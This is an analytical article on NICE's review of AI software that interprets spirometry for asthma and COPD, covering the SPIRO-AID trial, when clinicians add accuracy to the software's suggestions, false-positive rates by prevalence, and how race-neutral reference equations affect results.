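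Accountability is harder to assign when several people are involved. A healthcare assistant may run the test, the software suggests asthma, a nurse agrees, and a GP who has not seen the patient prescribes an inhaler. ARTP asked NICE to specify who is accountable when software influences a diagnosis, and to have staff record it. NICE replied by pointing to the condition that a professional makes the final diagnosis. That condition identifies who must answer for the diagnosis, but not how the assistant, the nurse and the GP should divide the responsibility or what they should record. Clinicians may also feel safer accepting the software's suggestion, because overriding it leaves a record of advice they ignored.

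### Whether the requirement only adds delay

Critics can object that a compulsory sign-off slows down care and adds little accuracy. Patients already wait for spirometry, and NICE cites a 2021 estimate that 200 to 250 people in every 500,000 were waiting for a test. If a practice has someone who can run the test but nobody qualified to interpret it, the results have to wait for a professional who may agree with the software anyway.

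NICE's assessors used an economic model to estimate the value of more accurate or faster testing for adults with suspected asthma. They assumed either that the software raised sensitivity from 37% to 47%, or that it raised the share of patients tested within six months from 63.2% to 70%. Over ten years, the gain in accuracy was worth about four hours of full health per patient, and the faster testing about one day. On these figures, requiring a doctor to make the final diagnosis could do more harm than the extra accuracy would prevent if it delayed many tests. The inputs are assumptions, and NICE treats the results only as illustrations.

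Having a professional read the results adds a modest cost. Adams and colleagues propose that a lower-paid member of staff run the test and software interpret it. They estimate this would save £15.01 per test compared with a senior nurse who spends 45 minutes on the test and 10 minutes on the reading. The nurse's time costs about 54p a minute, so keeping the 10-minute reading would reduce the saving to about £9.65. If the software cut the reading to 5.6 minutes, the saving would be about £12. Most of the saving comes from having cheaper staff run the test, which NICE's condition does not forbid.

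One NHS service has tried something similar. According to NICE's assessors, a support worker ran the tests with ArtiQ.Spiro under the supervision of accredited staff, and the service still increased its tests from 300 to 375 a month. But the evidence is a conference poster with few details, and only 17% of the staff who answered a survey were satisfied with the new service compared with the nurse-led one.

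The main reply to the objection is that clinicians contribute more than accuracy. Studies score each reading against a reference diagnosis, but a patient may have two diseases at once, or need someone to explain the result and reconsider it if the inhaler does not work. If the software is right 90% of the time, one patient in ten still gets the wrong diagnosis, and someone who knows the patient has the best chance of noticing.

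Accountability is a weaker reason for having a doctor check every case. Hospitals are already responsible for the machines that count blood cells, and staff do not recheck every count. A hospital could take responsibility for lung function software in the same way, by testing it regularly and investigating its errors. However, a doctor interprets a blood count, whereas a software suggestion of COPD can go straight into a patient's record and lead to years of treatment.

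The value of the requirement therefore depends on the professional having information that the software lacks. The National Institute for Health and Care Research, which funds health research, commented on NICE's draft that in some areas, including parts of Wales, a central clinic runs the test but nobody pays for an interpretation, so the results go back to GPs who cannot read them and guess from the automated report. A GP in that position can usefully add the patient's history but cannot check the reading, and if the GP has not assessed the patient either, requiring a signature only delays the diagnosis.

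## Whether a doctor raises or lowers the software's accuracy

A doctor who checks the software's suggestions will correct some errors but also reject some correct suggestions. This improves accuracy only if the corrections outnumber the correct suggestions rejected. In the Leuven experiment by Das and colleagues, pulmonologists using the software did better than the software alone. In SPIRO-AID, the randomised trial of ArtiQ.Spiro that NICE considered, primary care clinicians using the software apparently did worse than the software alone.

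### What SPIRO-AID tested

Researchers led by Will Man, a respiratory consultant at Royal Brompton and Harefield hospitals, ran the trial with public funding and published it in NEJM AI in 2025. Topalovic, who co-founded ArtiQ, co-wrote the protocol with Doe and colleagues. It set a target of 228 clinicians and excluded respiratory consultants. The team recruited 234 people who refer patients for spirometry, perform it or interpret it in British primary care. Of the 133 who finished, 42% were GPs and 54% were on the national register of people certified in spirometry.

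The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to read 50 old patient records online with or without ArtiQ.Spiro's report. For each record, the clinicians named a preferred diagnosis and a second possibility, identified the pattern, graded the quality of the FEV1 and FVC, and rated their confidence. According to NICE, 20 of the 50 patients had COPD, 10 had normal spirometry, and there were five each with asthma, ILD, other obstructive disease, and other or unidentifiable disease. NICE's assessors, who obtained the trial data, counted six with asthma.

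| Share of records right | With software | Without software | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred diagnosis | 58.7% | 49.7% | 9.0 points |
| Either of the top two diagnoses | 74.1% | 66.8% | 7.3 points |
| Pattern | 64.9% | 65.8% | −0.9 points |
| Quality grade for FEV1 | 68.3% | 63.3% | 5.0 points |
| Quality grade for FVC | 54.7% | 43.9% | 10.8 points |

Clinicians got about 29 of the 50 preferred diagnoses right with the software's help, and about 25 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 4.5 to 13.3 percentage points. The gain was similar for GPs and other clinicians, and for people on and off the national register.

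Both scores are low. Answering "COPD" for every record would have scored 40%, only ten points below the unassisted clinicians' average.

The software also made the clinicians' scores much more alike. The standard deviation was 16.6 points without the software and 7.0 with it. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, about 28% of the unassisted clinicians and fewer than 1% of the assisted ones did worse than someone who always answers "COPD". On the same assumption, about 11% of the unassisted clinicians and 5% of the assisted ones scored above 70%. The software therefore helped the weakest clinicians a great deal and may have lowered the scores of a few of the best.

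A spread of seven points is about what luck alone would produce among equally skilled readers. If each reader has a 58.7% chance of being right on each of 50 records, the standard deviation of their scores is √(0.587 × 0.413 / 50), or 7.0 points. So differences in skill between clinicians almost disappeared when they used the software. This would happen if most of them followed its suggestions most of the time. The narrower gap is good for a patient who would otherwise have seen a weak reader, but it suggests that the clinicians added little judgement of their own.

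Most of the gain came from the 20 COPD records, on which the assisted clinicians were 15.9 points more accurate, or about 3.2 extra correct answers per clinician. The total gain was 4.5 answers, so only about 1.3 came from the other 30 records, where accuracy rose by roughly 4 points. In a practice where one patient in ten had COPD, the average gain would be between 5 and 6 points if the gains in each group stayed the same.

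ArtiQ.Spiro's report names the pattern, yet the clinicians who had the report were no better at identifying it. They may have skipped that part, or the expert who set the correct patterns may have used different cut-offs from the software. Either way, their better diagnoses probably came from copying or considering the disease the software suggested, rather than from classifying the test better.

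### Where accounts of the trial differ

Alobaidi writes that the software improved pattern interpretation and self-rated confidence. NICE reports no improvement in pattern interpretation and a rise in confidence that was not statistically significant. NICE's account is more credible because it gives the pattern scores for both groups and its assessors worked with the trial's data. However, NICE's text gives pattern scores for COPD of 53.7% with the software and 56.3% without, while one of its tables gives the reverse. Neither set of scores shows a clear difference.

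NICE counts 67 clinicians with the software and 66 without, but the investigators have also reported 66 with and 67 without. This discrepancy makes no practical difference to the result.

Who set the reference diagnoses matters more. NICE refers to two respiratory physiologists in one place and two pulmonologists in another. The investigators describe three pulmonologists who independently reviewed each patient's general practice and hospital notes and any test results, then agreed on a diagnosis. The investigators' account is more likely to be right, with a physiologist setting only the quality grades and patterns. A diagnosis from the full notes is a better standard because it depends less on the spirometry that the software used.

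Alobaidi also says all 133 clinicians read all 50 records, but according to NICE, the trial counted anyone who had read at least 35 within eight weeks and expressed the score as a percentage of 50. If unread records counted as wrong, a clinician who stopped at 35 could score no more than 70%, and some of the wide spread in scores without the software could come from unread records. NICE says the main result held when the researchers tested other assumptions about missing data.

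### The clinicians who left

Of the 234 clinicians, 101 (43%) did not finish. If the researchers split the 234 evenly, about 50 left from each group, so the software's report did not make people much more or less likely to stay. But different kinds of people may have left each group. For example, weak readers may have given up sooner without the software's help, which would make the unassisted group look better than it should and understate the gain from the software.

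The 57% of people who stayed gained 9 points on average. If the software would have made no difference to the other 43%, the average gain across all 234 would be about 5 points. For that average to be zero, the software would have had to lower the scores of those who left by about 12 points on average, which seems unlikely.

The clinicians who stayed in the trial were probably keener and better trained than most. More than half were on the spirometry register, which is voluntary and listed only 1,947 people in English primary care in August 2025. They also worked from old records and could not question or examine patients, so the trial measured how well they interpret tests, not how well they diagnose patients in a consultation.

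### Whether the software did better alone

Royal Brompton and Harefield hospitals' *Study shows AI helps clinicians diagnose lung conditions more accurately* (2025) states that the software alone was more accurate than clinicians with or without it, but gives no figure for the software's accuracy. Clinicians using the software were 58.7% accurate, so the software alone must have been right on at least 30 of the 50 records.

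In a validation study, Sunjaya and colleagues ran the same software on 1,113 primary care patients in north-west London, and NICE lists the share of cases of each disease that the software identified. As a rough check, the table applies those shares to the patients in SPIRO-AID.

| Reference diagnosis | Records in SPIRO-AID | Share the software identified in London | Expected correct |
|---|---|---|---|
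| COPD | 20 | 84.0% | 16.8 |
| Normal | 10 | 33.3% | 3.3 |
| Asthma | 5 | 55.1% | 2.8 |
| ILD | 5 | 75.1% | 3.8 |
| Other obstructive disease | 5 | 0% | 0 |
| Other or unidentifiable | 5 | 2.1% | 0.1 |

The expected total is about 27 of the 50 records, or 53%, which is below the assisted clinicians' score. The hospitals' statement could still be true, because chance could easily add three records to that total, and the 33.3% for normal results comes from only 30 people. But a lead of more than a few points over the assisted clinicians would be surprising.

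The 50 patients may even come from the same group. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Spirometry Interpretation Performance of Primary Care Clinicians With/Without AI Software (SPIRO-AID)* says that the researchers planned to draw them at random from 1,122 patients tested in Hillingdon, in north-west London, between 2015 and 2018. Only 2.7% of patients in the London study had normal results, so a purely random draw of 50 from a similar group would have included one or two. SPIRO-AID had ten, so the researchers probably chose a set number from each disease category. The extra normal results may have lowered the software's score, since it often mistakes healthy people for ill ones.

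### When a doctor adds accuracy

Three numbers determine whether a doctor makes the software's diagnoses more accurate. Let p be the share of patients for whom the software is right, a the share of its correct suggestions that the doctor keeps, and b the share of its wrong suggestions that the doctor replaces with the right diagnosis. Then:

assisted accuracy = pa + (1 − p)b

The doctor adds accuracy only if this is greater than p, which rearranges to:

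(1 − p)b > p(1 − a)

The left side is the share of patients for whom the doctor corrects an error by the software, and the right side is the share for whom the doctor rejects a correct suggestion.

Suppose a doctor keeps 90% of the software's correct suggestions (a = 0.9). In the Leuven experiment, the software was right for 15 of 24 patients (p = 0.625). The doctor would lose 1.5 of the 15 correct answers and would have to correct 1.5 of the nine errors, or about 17%, to match the software's accuracy. In the 2019 experiment by Topalovic and colleagues, the software was right for 41 of 50 patients (p = 0.82) and also made nine errors. The same doctor would lose 4.1 correct answers and would have to correct 4.1 of the nine errors, or about 46%.

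The table gives the share of errors that a doctor has to correct to break even, for different values of p and a.

| Software right (p) | Doctor keeps 80% of correct suggestions | Keeps 90% | Keeps 95% | Keeps 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 62.5% | 33% | 17% | 8% | 2% |
| 75% | 60% | 30% | 15% | 3% |
| 82% | 91% | 46% | 23% | 5% |
| 90% | Impossible | 90% | 45% | 9% |

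The impossible entry appears because the doctor would have to correct more errors than the software makes to match its accuracy. If the software is right for more than about 91% of patients, a doctor who keeps 90% of its correct suggestions would lower the accuracy even by correcting every error.

To correct a wrong suggestion, the doctor must both reject it and find the right diagnosis. With a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows bleeding, rejecting the wrong answer gives the right one. But a doctor who rejects a wrong suggestion of COPD still has to choose between asthma, interstitial lung disease, a heart problem and others. This makes it harder to raise the share of wrong suggestions that doctors correct in lung function testing.

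The combined accuracy of the doctor and the software also depends on which suggestions the doctor rejects. If a doctor ignores the software for a random third of patients and uses his own diagnosis instead, the combined accuracy falls between the doctor's and the software's. A doctor who is less accurate than the software therefore makes the result worse than the software alone. The two together can be more accurate than either alone only if the doctor overrides the software more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

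A doctor can more easily raise the software's accuracy by reviewing only the patients for whom it gives a low probability. In the 2019 experiment, seven of the software's nine errors had probabilities below 50%. Suppose that 15 of the 50 patients had probabilities that low, so that the software was right for eight of them. A doctor who keeps 90% of correct suggestions would lose an average of 0.8 of those eight, and would break even by correcting about 11% of the seven errors. Among the other 35 patients, the software makes only two errors, and the same doctor would lose an average of 3.3 correct suggestions by reviewing them. If accuracy is the only aim, it is therefore better for the doctor not to review those 35.

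Overall accuracy counts all errors equally, but some do more harm than others. Missing interstitial lung disease can delay treatment for years, while confusing two kinds of airway disease may matter less. A doctor could therefore lower overall accuracy and still prevent the most harmful errors.

### Why the two lung studies point different ways

In the Leuven experiment, pulmonologists using the software were more accurate than either the software alone or pulmonologists without it, so they must have had some ability to tell when it was wrong. By the earlier estimate, if they kept 90% of its correct suggestions, they were right in about half of the cases it got wrong. They needed only 17% to match the software's accuracy.

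In SPIRO-AID, the clinicians scored 49.7% alone and 58.7% with the software. The software alone scored at least 60%, if the hospitals' statement is right. That would put the clinicians using the software between the unaided clinicians and the software alone, as would happen if they had overridden its suggestions more or less at random. If the software was right on 60% of records and the clinicians kept 90% of its correct suggestions, they would have corrected about 12% of its errors. They would have needed to correct 15% to match the software's accuracy.

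Expertise explains part of the difference. Pulmonologists read these tests regularly, and SPIRO-AID excluded respiratory consultants. The pulmonologists also had lung volumes and diffusing capacity, which can show that the software's suggestion does not fit, while the primary care clinicians had only spirometry. The swapped cases in the Leuven experiment also made it easier for the doctors to improve on the software's accuracy.

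However, the contrast depends on the hospitals' statement. If the software was right on only 53% of the SPIRO-AID records, as the London results suggest, the assisted clinicians were about five percentage points more accurate than the software, and the two studies' results are consistent. The software's score on the 50 records would settle this.

The pilot in six Belgian practices gives a better estimate of how GPs handle suggestions about their own patients. The GPs agreed with the pulmonologists' diagnosis for 68% of patients. NICE reports that the software agreed with the pulmonologists for 82% and that the GPs agreed with the software for 77%. If these figures cover the same patients, they limit the possible values of a and b.

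The GPs and the software disagreed about 23% of patients, and the software's accuracy was 14 percentage points higher. So the software was right and the GP wrong for between 14% and 18.5% of patients, and the GP was right and the software wrong for at most 4.5%. The GPs therefore rejected between 17% and 23% of the software's correct suggestions and corrected at most a quarter of its errors. To match the software's accuracy while rejecting that many correct suggestions, they would have had to correct at least 78% of its errors.

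NICE's assessors say in one place that the pulmonologists in this small pilot did not use the software, and in another that it was unclear whether they did. If the pulmonologists had seen the software's suggestions, its score would be too high.

### Clinicians and AI in other fields

Experiments in other fields have found a similar pattern. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a JAMA essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. The essay cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Pairing people with AI improved the results when the people were better than the AI, but produced worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better.

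This is partly because better software leaves the doctor fewer errors to correct and more correct suggestions to wrongly reject, which makes it harder for the doctor to add accuracy. If the hospitals' statement is right, both lung studies fit this explanation. The pulmonologists were more accurate than their software and improved on its results, while the primary care clinicians were less accurate than theirs and did not.

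This pattern is an average, though, and may not hold in every case. Without the swapped patients, the Leuven software would have been more accurate than the unaided pulmonologists, so the meta-analysis suggests that it would also do better alone than with a pulmonologist. The earlier estimates instead suggest that the two together would be more accurate, but nobody has run the experiment without the swapped patients.

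Medical Economics also describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. This is a milder result than that of the meta-analysis, which found that adding a doctor made performance worse.

One cause may be that doctors are reluctant to take advice from software. About three quarters of the studies on this subject found that people distrust and override an algorithm even after hearing that it is more accurate, and the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. This reluctance lowers a, the share of the software's correct suggestions that the doctor keeps. When the software is right for 82% of patients, a doctor who keeps 80% of its correct suggestions has to correct 91% of its errors to match its accuracy, compared with 46% for a doctor who keeps 90%.

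A large loss of this kind occurred with GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of the same JAMA essay, reports that GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians using it had 76%. The scores are not shares of patients diagnosed correctly. As a rough illustration, if they were, the physicians would have kept 83% of the model's correct diagnoses if they corrected none of its errors, and less if they corrected some.

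Changing how doctors and software work together can close much of this gap. In a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and a language model assessed each case separately, and the model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians were right in 85% of cases when they saw the model's opinion before giving their own and 82% when they saw it after, compared with 75% for those with only the usual reference sources. But neither arrangement differed significantly from the model working alone, so the trial gives no good evidence that the doctors made the model more accurate.

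Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception for radiology in their JAMA essay. They think radiologists and AI still work best together, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians in that field. Some other studies since 2024 have found physicians equal to or better than AI, including in diagnosing an intermittent irregular heartbeat and in cases with atypical features.

The essay argues for letting AI work alone. One of its four authors runs an AI clinic company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI. According to epocrates, the authors dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies had used older versions of ChatGPT. They also acknowledge that nearly all their evidence comes from written cases and simulated patients. The main result about human-AI pairs comes from the meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which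 does not depend on the essay's selection of recent studies.

Most of these medical studies also tested language models that were given the full details of a patient's case, while ArtiQ.Spiro receives little more than the breathing test. Doctors should find it easier to correct software that has so little information. If lung function software starts using the patient's history and scans, its accuracy will probably rise and doctors will have less to add.

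Emanuel and his co-authors compare medicine to chess, in which a person and a computer together were once stronger than a computer alone, but by 2017 the computer was better without the person. They warn that doctors who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to check it, as has already happened to some endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. In the formula, this would lower b while better software raised the level b must reach.

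Unlike a chess player, who sees the same board as the computer, a doctor can learn things from the patient that the software never receives. SPIRO-AID could not measure the value of this information because the clinicians in the trial had no patients to ask.

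## How the software performs on ordinary patients and imperfect tests

The original software was trained on data from hospital patients. The best evidence of how ArtiQ.Spiro performs in general practice comes from north-west London, where Sunjaya and colleagues ran it on the records of 1,113 adults.

### The London patients

Between 2015 and 2019, GPs had sent the patients to community clinics in Hillingdon because of a cough, wheeze, breathlessness or trouble exercising. Health workers without specialist accreditation tested them with a hand-held spirometer and did not give a bronchodilator. An engineer entered the breathing curves and each patient's age, sex, height, weight, ethnicity and smoking history into the software, but had no access to medical records.

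Two pulmonologists, who had not seen the software's results, separately read each patient's GP and hospital notes and chose one main diagnosis. They initially agreed on 87% of patients and agreed on another 11% after discussion. A third pulmonologist decided the remaining 15 cases. Topalovic and several other ArtiQ staff co-wrote the paper, but the pulmonologists who made the diagnoses worked for the NHS.

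Each row of the table shows how the software labelled the patients with one reference diagnosis. The counts come from the percentages in the paper.

| Reference diagnosis | COPD | Asthma | ILD | Normal | Other obstructive | Unidentified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPD (543) | 456 | 45 | 28 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Asthma (107) | 18 | 59 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| ILD (249) | 12 | 19 | 187 | 19 | 3 | 9 |
| Normal (30) | 2 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
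| Other obstructive (89) | 27 | 38 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Unidentified (95) | 16 | 22 | 49 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Share of these labels that were right | 86% | 31% | 61% | 19% | 0% | 13% |

The software was right for 714 patients, or 64%, compared with 74% to 82% in the Leuven tests that included lung volumes and diffusing capacity.

The software did best on COPD, with a sensitivity of 84.0% and a specificity of 86.8%. A simple cut-off, a ratio below 0.70, picked out 492 of the 543 patients with COPD, 36 more than the software did. But it also picked out 185 people without the disease, whereas the software wrongly suggested COPD for 75.

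Most of the patients with COPD had advanced disease, which was easier to find. The software found 91% to 92% of patients in the two most severe GOLD stages (based on FEV1), 77% in stage 2, and 61% in stage 1, which had only 38 patients. If everyone with COPD had been in stage 1 or 2, the software would have found about 74% of them.

The software also missed all 34 COPD patients recorded as non-smokers, though it found 90% of the current and former smokers with COPD. A model that gives smoking a lot of weight will usually be right about COPD, but the software seems to be almost no help in finding the disease in people who have never smoked.

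The software identified 59 of the 107 patients with asthma, and only 59 of its 191 suggestions of asthma were right. It had no results for nitric oxide or bronchodilator response, which doctors use to diagnose asthma. It recognised none of the 89 patients with other obstructive disease, nearly all of whom had bronchiectasis, which doctors usually diagnose from a scan.

The software found 187 of the 249 patients with ILD, which surprised the researchers because doctors normally need a scan as well as lung function tests to diagnose this disease. They suggest that the software may pick up subtle signs, such as an unusually high FEV1/FVC ratio, before lung volumes fall below their normal limits. But it also gave the ILD label to about half of the "unidentified" group, whose patients mostly had heart failure or problems with the chest wall or diaphragm.

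These were not typical primary care patients. The clinics also did yearly reviews, rehabilitation assessments and home oxygen assessments, so many patients probably had a diagnosis already. Their average age was 70, and their average FEV1 was 57% of the predicted value.

### Healthy people labelled as ill

Only 30 of the 1,113 patients had normal lungs according to the pulmonologists, and the software recognised 10 of them. It labelled another 10 as having ILD, 8 as having asthma and 2 as having COPD. Because the group is so small, the true share it recognises could be anywhere from 17% to 53%.

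These 30 people were also harder to classify than healthy volunteers would be. All of them had symptoms, and the pulmonologists immediately agreed on only 16. More than half were obese, compared with 37% of all the patients. Obesity can lower FVC, which can look like the small lungs of ILD, and the software was less accurate for obese patients in general (56%, versus 69% for people of normal weight).

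Sunjaya and colleagues report that the developers tried to adapt the hospital model to healthy people by training it on 1,609 hospital patients and 500 healthy people from UK Biobank. They used a method designed for data in which some categories are much larger than others. Such methods usually give each category similar weight, so this version probably still suggests rare diseases too often for an ordinary clinic.

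The software had an AUROC of 0.871 for recognising normal lungs, so it usually gave healthy patients a higher probability of "normal" than it gave ill patients. But for two thirds of the healthy patients, it still rated some disease as most likely. Developers may be able to fix part of this problem by adjusting the probabilities for a clinic with more healthy patients, although they would need data from such a clinic to do it well.

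In NICE's *Digital technologies for applying algorithms to spirometry to support asthma and COPD* (2026), the committee worried that errors like these could lead to many people being treated for a disease they do not have, or being given a "life-long label" of it. A diagnosis in the record can shape how later doctors interpret a cough. Treatment also carries risks. The committee gave the example of bronchodilators, which may be linked to heart problems.

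The number of false disease labels depends on how many healthy people take the test. If 500 of every 1,000 people tested were healthy and the software recognised a third of them, 333 would get a disease label. Given the margin of error for the London result, that number could be between about 240 and 410. These would be wrong suggestions rather than wrong diagnoses, since NICE requires a healthcare professional to make the final diagnosis.

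The software also missed disease in London, where 43 of the 53 patients it called normal had a disease, including 19 with ILD. The share of wrong "normal" results would be much lower in a practice with more healthy people, but any doctor who stops investigating after a "normal" result could miss a serious disease.

### What a positive result means in an ordinary practice

In London, 86% of the software's COPD suggestions were right, largely because 49% of the patients had COPD. The share falls as the disease gets rarer:

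share right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of people tested who have the disease. The table applies the London sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 people at different prevalences.

| Prevalence of COPD | COPD found | COPD missed | Wrongly labelled COPD | Share of COPD labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
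| 49% (London) | 412 | 78 | 67 | 86% |
| 30% | 252 | 48 | 92 | 73% |
| 20% | 168 | 32 | 106 | 61% |
| 10% | 84 | 16 | 119 | 41% |
| 5% | 42 | 8 | 125 | 25% |

In the PUMA study of high-risk primary care patients, about 20% had COPD by the 0.70 rule. At that prevalence, roughly four in ten of the software's COPD labels would be wrong, and at 10%, most would be. The absence of a COPD label becomes more reliable as the disease gets rarer. At 10% prevalence, 98% of people without the label would not have COPD.

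These figures assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in a different group of patients, which is unlikely. Of the 75 people whom the software wrongly labelled as having COPD, 73 had another disease, such as bronchiectasis or asthma, and 2 were among the 30 healthy people. If the software wrongly suggested COPD for 1 in 15 people without it, as it did in the healthy group, 58% of its COPD labels would be right at 10% prevalence instead of 41%. But with only 30 healthy people, the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 22%. Milder disease would lower the share of correct labels from 41% to 38%, assuming a sensitivity of 74%, as in the two mildest stages, and the original specificity.

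The effect is much stronger for ILD because the disease is rare outside specialist clinics. The software had a sensitivity of 75.1% and a specificity of 85.9% for ILD. If 1% of the people tested had ILD, the software would find 7 or 8 cases in every 1,000 people and wrongly suggest ILD for about 140 others, so only about one suggestion in twenty would be right. Sunjaya and colleagues warn that a wrong suggestion of ILD could lead to unnecessary tests, referrals and anxiety if nobody considers how likely the disease was beforehand.

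### Patients who are not white

The original Leuven model was trained only on data from white patients. In London, 23% of the patients were not white, and the software was right for 56.2% of them, compared with 66.5% of white patients. Sunjaya and colleagues suggest that the training data may explain this gap, and that retraining the software on more diverse patients could help.

The paper's own figures suggest another explanation. COPD is the disease the software recognises best, and 58% of the white patients had it, compared with only 18% of the others. The table shows patients with COPD separately from everyone else.

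| Patients | White, software right | Other ethnicities, software right |
|---|---|---|
| With COPD | 415 of 497 (83.5%) | 41 of 46 (89.1%) |
| Without COPD | 154 of 358 (43.0%) | 104 of 212 (49.1%) |
| All | 569 of 855 (66.5%) | 145 of 258 (56.2%) |

Within each type of patient, the software did slightly better for patients who were not white. Their overall score is lower because fewer of them had COPD. If the software recognised each of the six diagnoses equally well in both groups, the different mix of diagnoses would make it right for about 67% of the white patients and 56% of the others, which almost exactly matches the actual results.

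So the London results give no good evidence that the software is less accurate for people who are not white than for white people with the same disease, but they do not prove that it is equally accurate. The study put everyone who was not white into one group of 258, so good results for South Asian patients, for example, could hide a problem affecting Black patients. Only 6 of the 30 healthy people were not white, which is too few to show whether the software wrongly labels some groups as ill more often than others.

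Whatever the cause of the overall gap, patients from groups in which COPD is less common are more likely to get a wrong suggestion.

### When the definition of normal changes

The choice of reference equation affects patients of different ethnicities even when the software contains no error, because the equation determines which results count as low. In April 2023, the American Thoracic Society advised laboratories to stop choosing equations by race and to use GLI Global for everyone. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* explains that "race-neutral" refers to how laboratories choose the equation. GLI Global itself is a weighted average of the older race-specific GLI spirometry equations.

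The older equations predicted smaller lungs for Black people than for white people of the same age, height and sex. Suppose the older equation predicts an FVC of 4.0 litres for a Black man, with a standard deviation of 0.50 litres. His lower limit of normal is then 4.0 − 1.645 × 0.50, or about 3.2 litres, so an FVC of 3.4 litres is normal. If the averaged equation predicts 4.4 litres, with a standard deviation of 0.55 litres, the limit rises to about 3.5 litres and the same result is abnormal. For a white man the prediction usually falls, so a result just below the old limit may become normal.

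*Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (Vyas, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied both sets of equations to patients at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. Switching to the averaged equation changed FEV1 or FVC from normal to abnormal for 19.2% of the 988 Black patients and from abnormal to normal for 15.0% of the 22,297 white patients. *Application of global lung function initiative global spirometry*, an analysis of 109,447 tests, found that the switch also raised percent-predicted results for Northeast Asian patients and lowered them for Southeast Asian patients.

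It is harder to tell which labels are right. Vyas and colleagues looked at how fast patients lost lung function, because people with undetected disease should lose it faster. Among Black patients, FEV1 fell by 2.06% a year in those who became abnormal under the new equation, 1.59% in those who were normal under both, and 1.89% in those who were abnormal under both. This fits the idea that the older equation missed disease, but the differences could be due to chance, and FVC did not show the same pattern.

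Other researchers have found that the two kinds of equation predict deaths and other outcomes about equally well but classify disease differently in millions of people, according to U.S. Medicine's *VA Disability Compensation Would Be Significantly Affected*. Predictive accuracy therefore can't settle which kind to use, and the choice affects not only treatment but also disability payments and access to jobs that require healthy lungs.

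The choice of reference equations also affects the full set of lung function tests. Russell, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, used the GLI equations to recalculate the results of 7,877 patients at a public hospital in Atlanta, 89% of whom were Black. Among the Black patients, the share with an abnormal FEV1 rose from 37.4% to 52.1%, and the share with a low TLC rose from 6.7% to 40.8%. Most of the rise in low TLC probably came from the hospital's old method, which used a 1964 equation for men and lowered the predicted lung volumes of Black patients by 12%. But the GLI equations for TLC and DLCO come from white populations only, and no race-neutral versions exist, so the 40.8% figure may be too high.

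In Atlanta, fewer than 1% of patients crossed the limit for the FEV1/FVC ratio when the equation changed, so software that looks for obstruction from the ratio alone would give almost the same answers with either equation. But the share of Black patients with a restrictive pattern rose from 6.1% to 36.6%, so software that looks for restriction could give very different answers.

A model trained on z-scores or percentages from the old equations, as the Leuven model was, may be less accurate once a clinic switches to new ones. The London clinics used the 2012 GLI equations, so Sunjaya and colleagues' results apply to those equations.

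### Children

For children, ArtiQ.Spiro only grades the test and identifies the pattern. NICE's committee noted that children's tests fail for technical reasons more often and are harder to interpret. It asked for more research on how accurate such software is for children.

The new equations affect children too. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* describes a study of 24,630 people aged 6 to 21 at two laboratories. Healio (2024) reports that switching to the new equations changed the reading for 22.1% of Black children and 7.3% of white children. Among children with asthma, the share with a normal pattern fell from 65.8% to 58.3% for Black children and rose from 74.4% to 76.4% for white children.

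According to VUMC's *Removing race improves accuracy of lung function testing in children* (2024), most of the change in Black children came from those whose results under the old equations suggested dysanapsis, in which the airways are narrow for the size of the lungs because the two grew at different rates. Under the new equations, the same results show obstruction of the kind seen in asthma. A doctor might then order more tests or prescribe inhaled steroids, which would help a child with undertreated asthma but expose a child without it to unnecessary treatment.

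### How many tests are good enough

Estimates of how many primary care tests are good enough to use range from 60% to more than 90%, and much of the difference comes from how strict the standard is. In a Dutch study, *Quality of spirometry and related diagnosis in primary care*, 13.4% of tests met every international criterion. Many of the others may still have been useful, because a blow that stops too early, for example, still gives a reliable FEV1, though not a reliable FVC.

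The international standards distinguish between an acceptable blow, which meets all the criteria, and a usable one, which does not meet them all but can still inform a decision. Technicians often disagree about which blows qualify.

In 2020, a Belgian team led by Das published neural networks trained to judge whether a blow into a spirometer was good enough to use. Of 36,873 curves from an American health survey, the team used most for training and 3,738 for testing. Each network received a 32-by-32-pixel image of the curve and standard measures of the blow. The networks agreed with technicians on whether a blow was acceptable in 87% of cases and on whether its FEV1 was usable in 92%. A program that applied only the numerical rules did worse on both. To judge whether the FEV1 was usable, the network relied mainly on the first second of the blow, which is the part FEV1 measures.

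The network's 92% accuracy is less impressive given that the technicians had labelled 93% of the curves usable, so a program that passed every blow would have scored 93%. The network is still far more useful than such a program, because it caught 96% of the unusable blows and passed 92% of the usable ones. In 1,000 blows, it would catch about 67 of the 70 unusable ones and wrongly reject about 74 good ones. A patient whose good blow is rejected has to blow again, which is usually a minor inconvenience during the appointment but a bigger problem if the patient has already gone home.

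López-Canay, Casal-Guisande and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Spirometry Quality Evaluation*, found only six studies of AI for checking spirometry, two of which used tests from primary care. Sensitivity in the six studies ranged from 60% to 99.5%. Two studies left out blows that the experts could not agree on, which makes the task easier than it is in a clinic.

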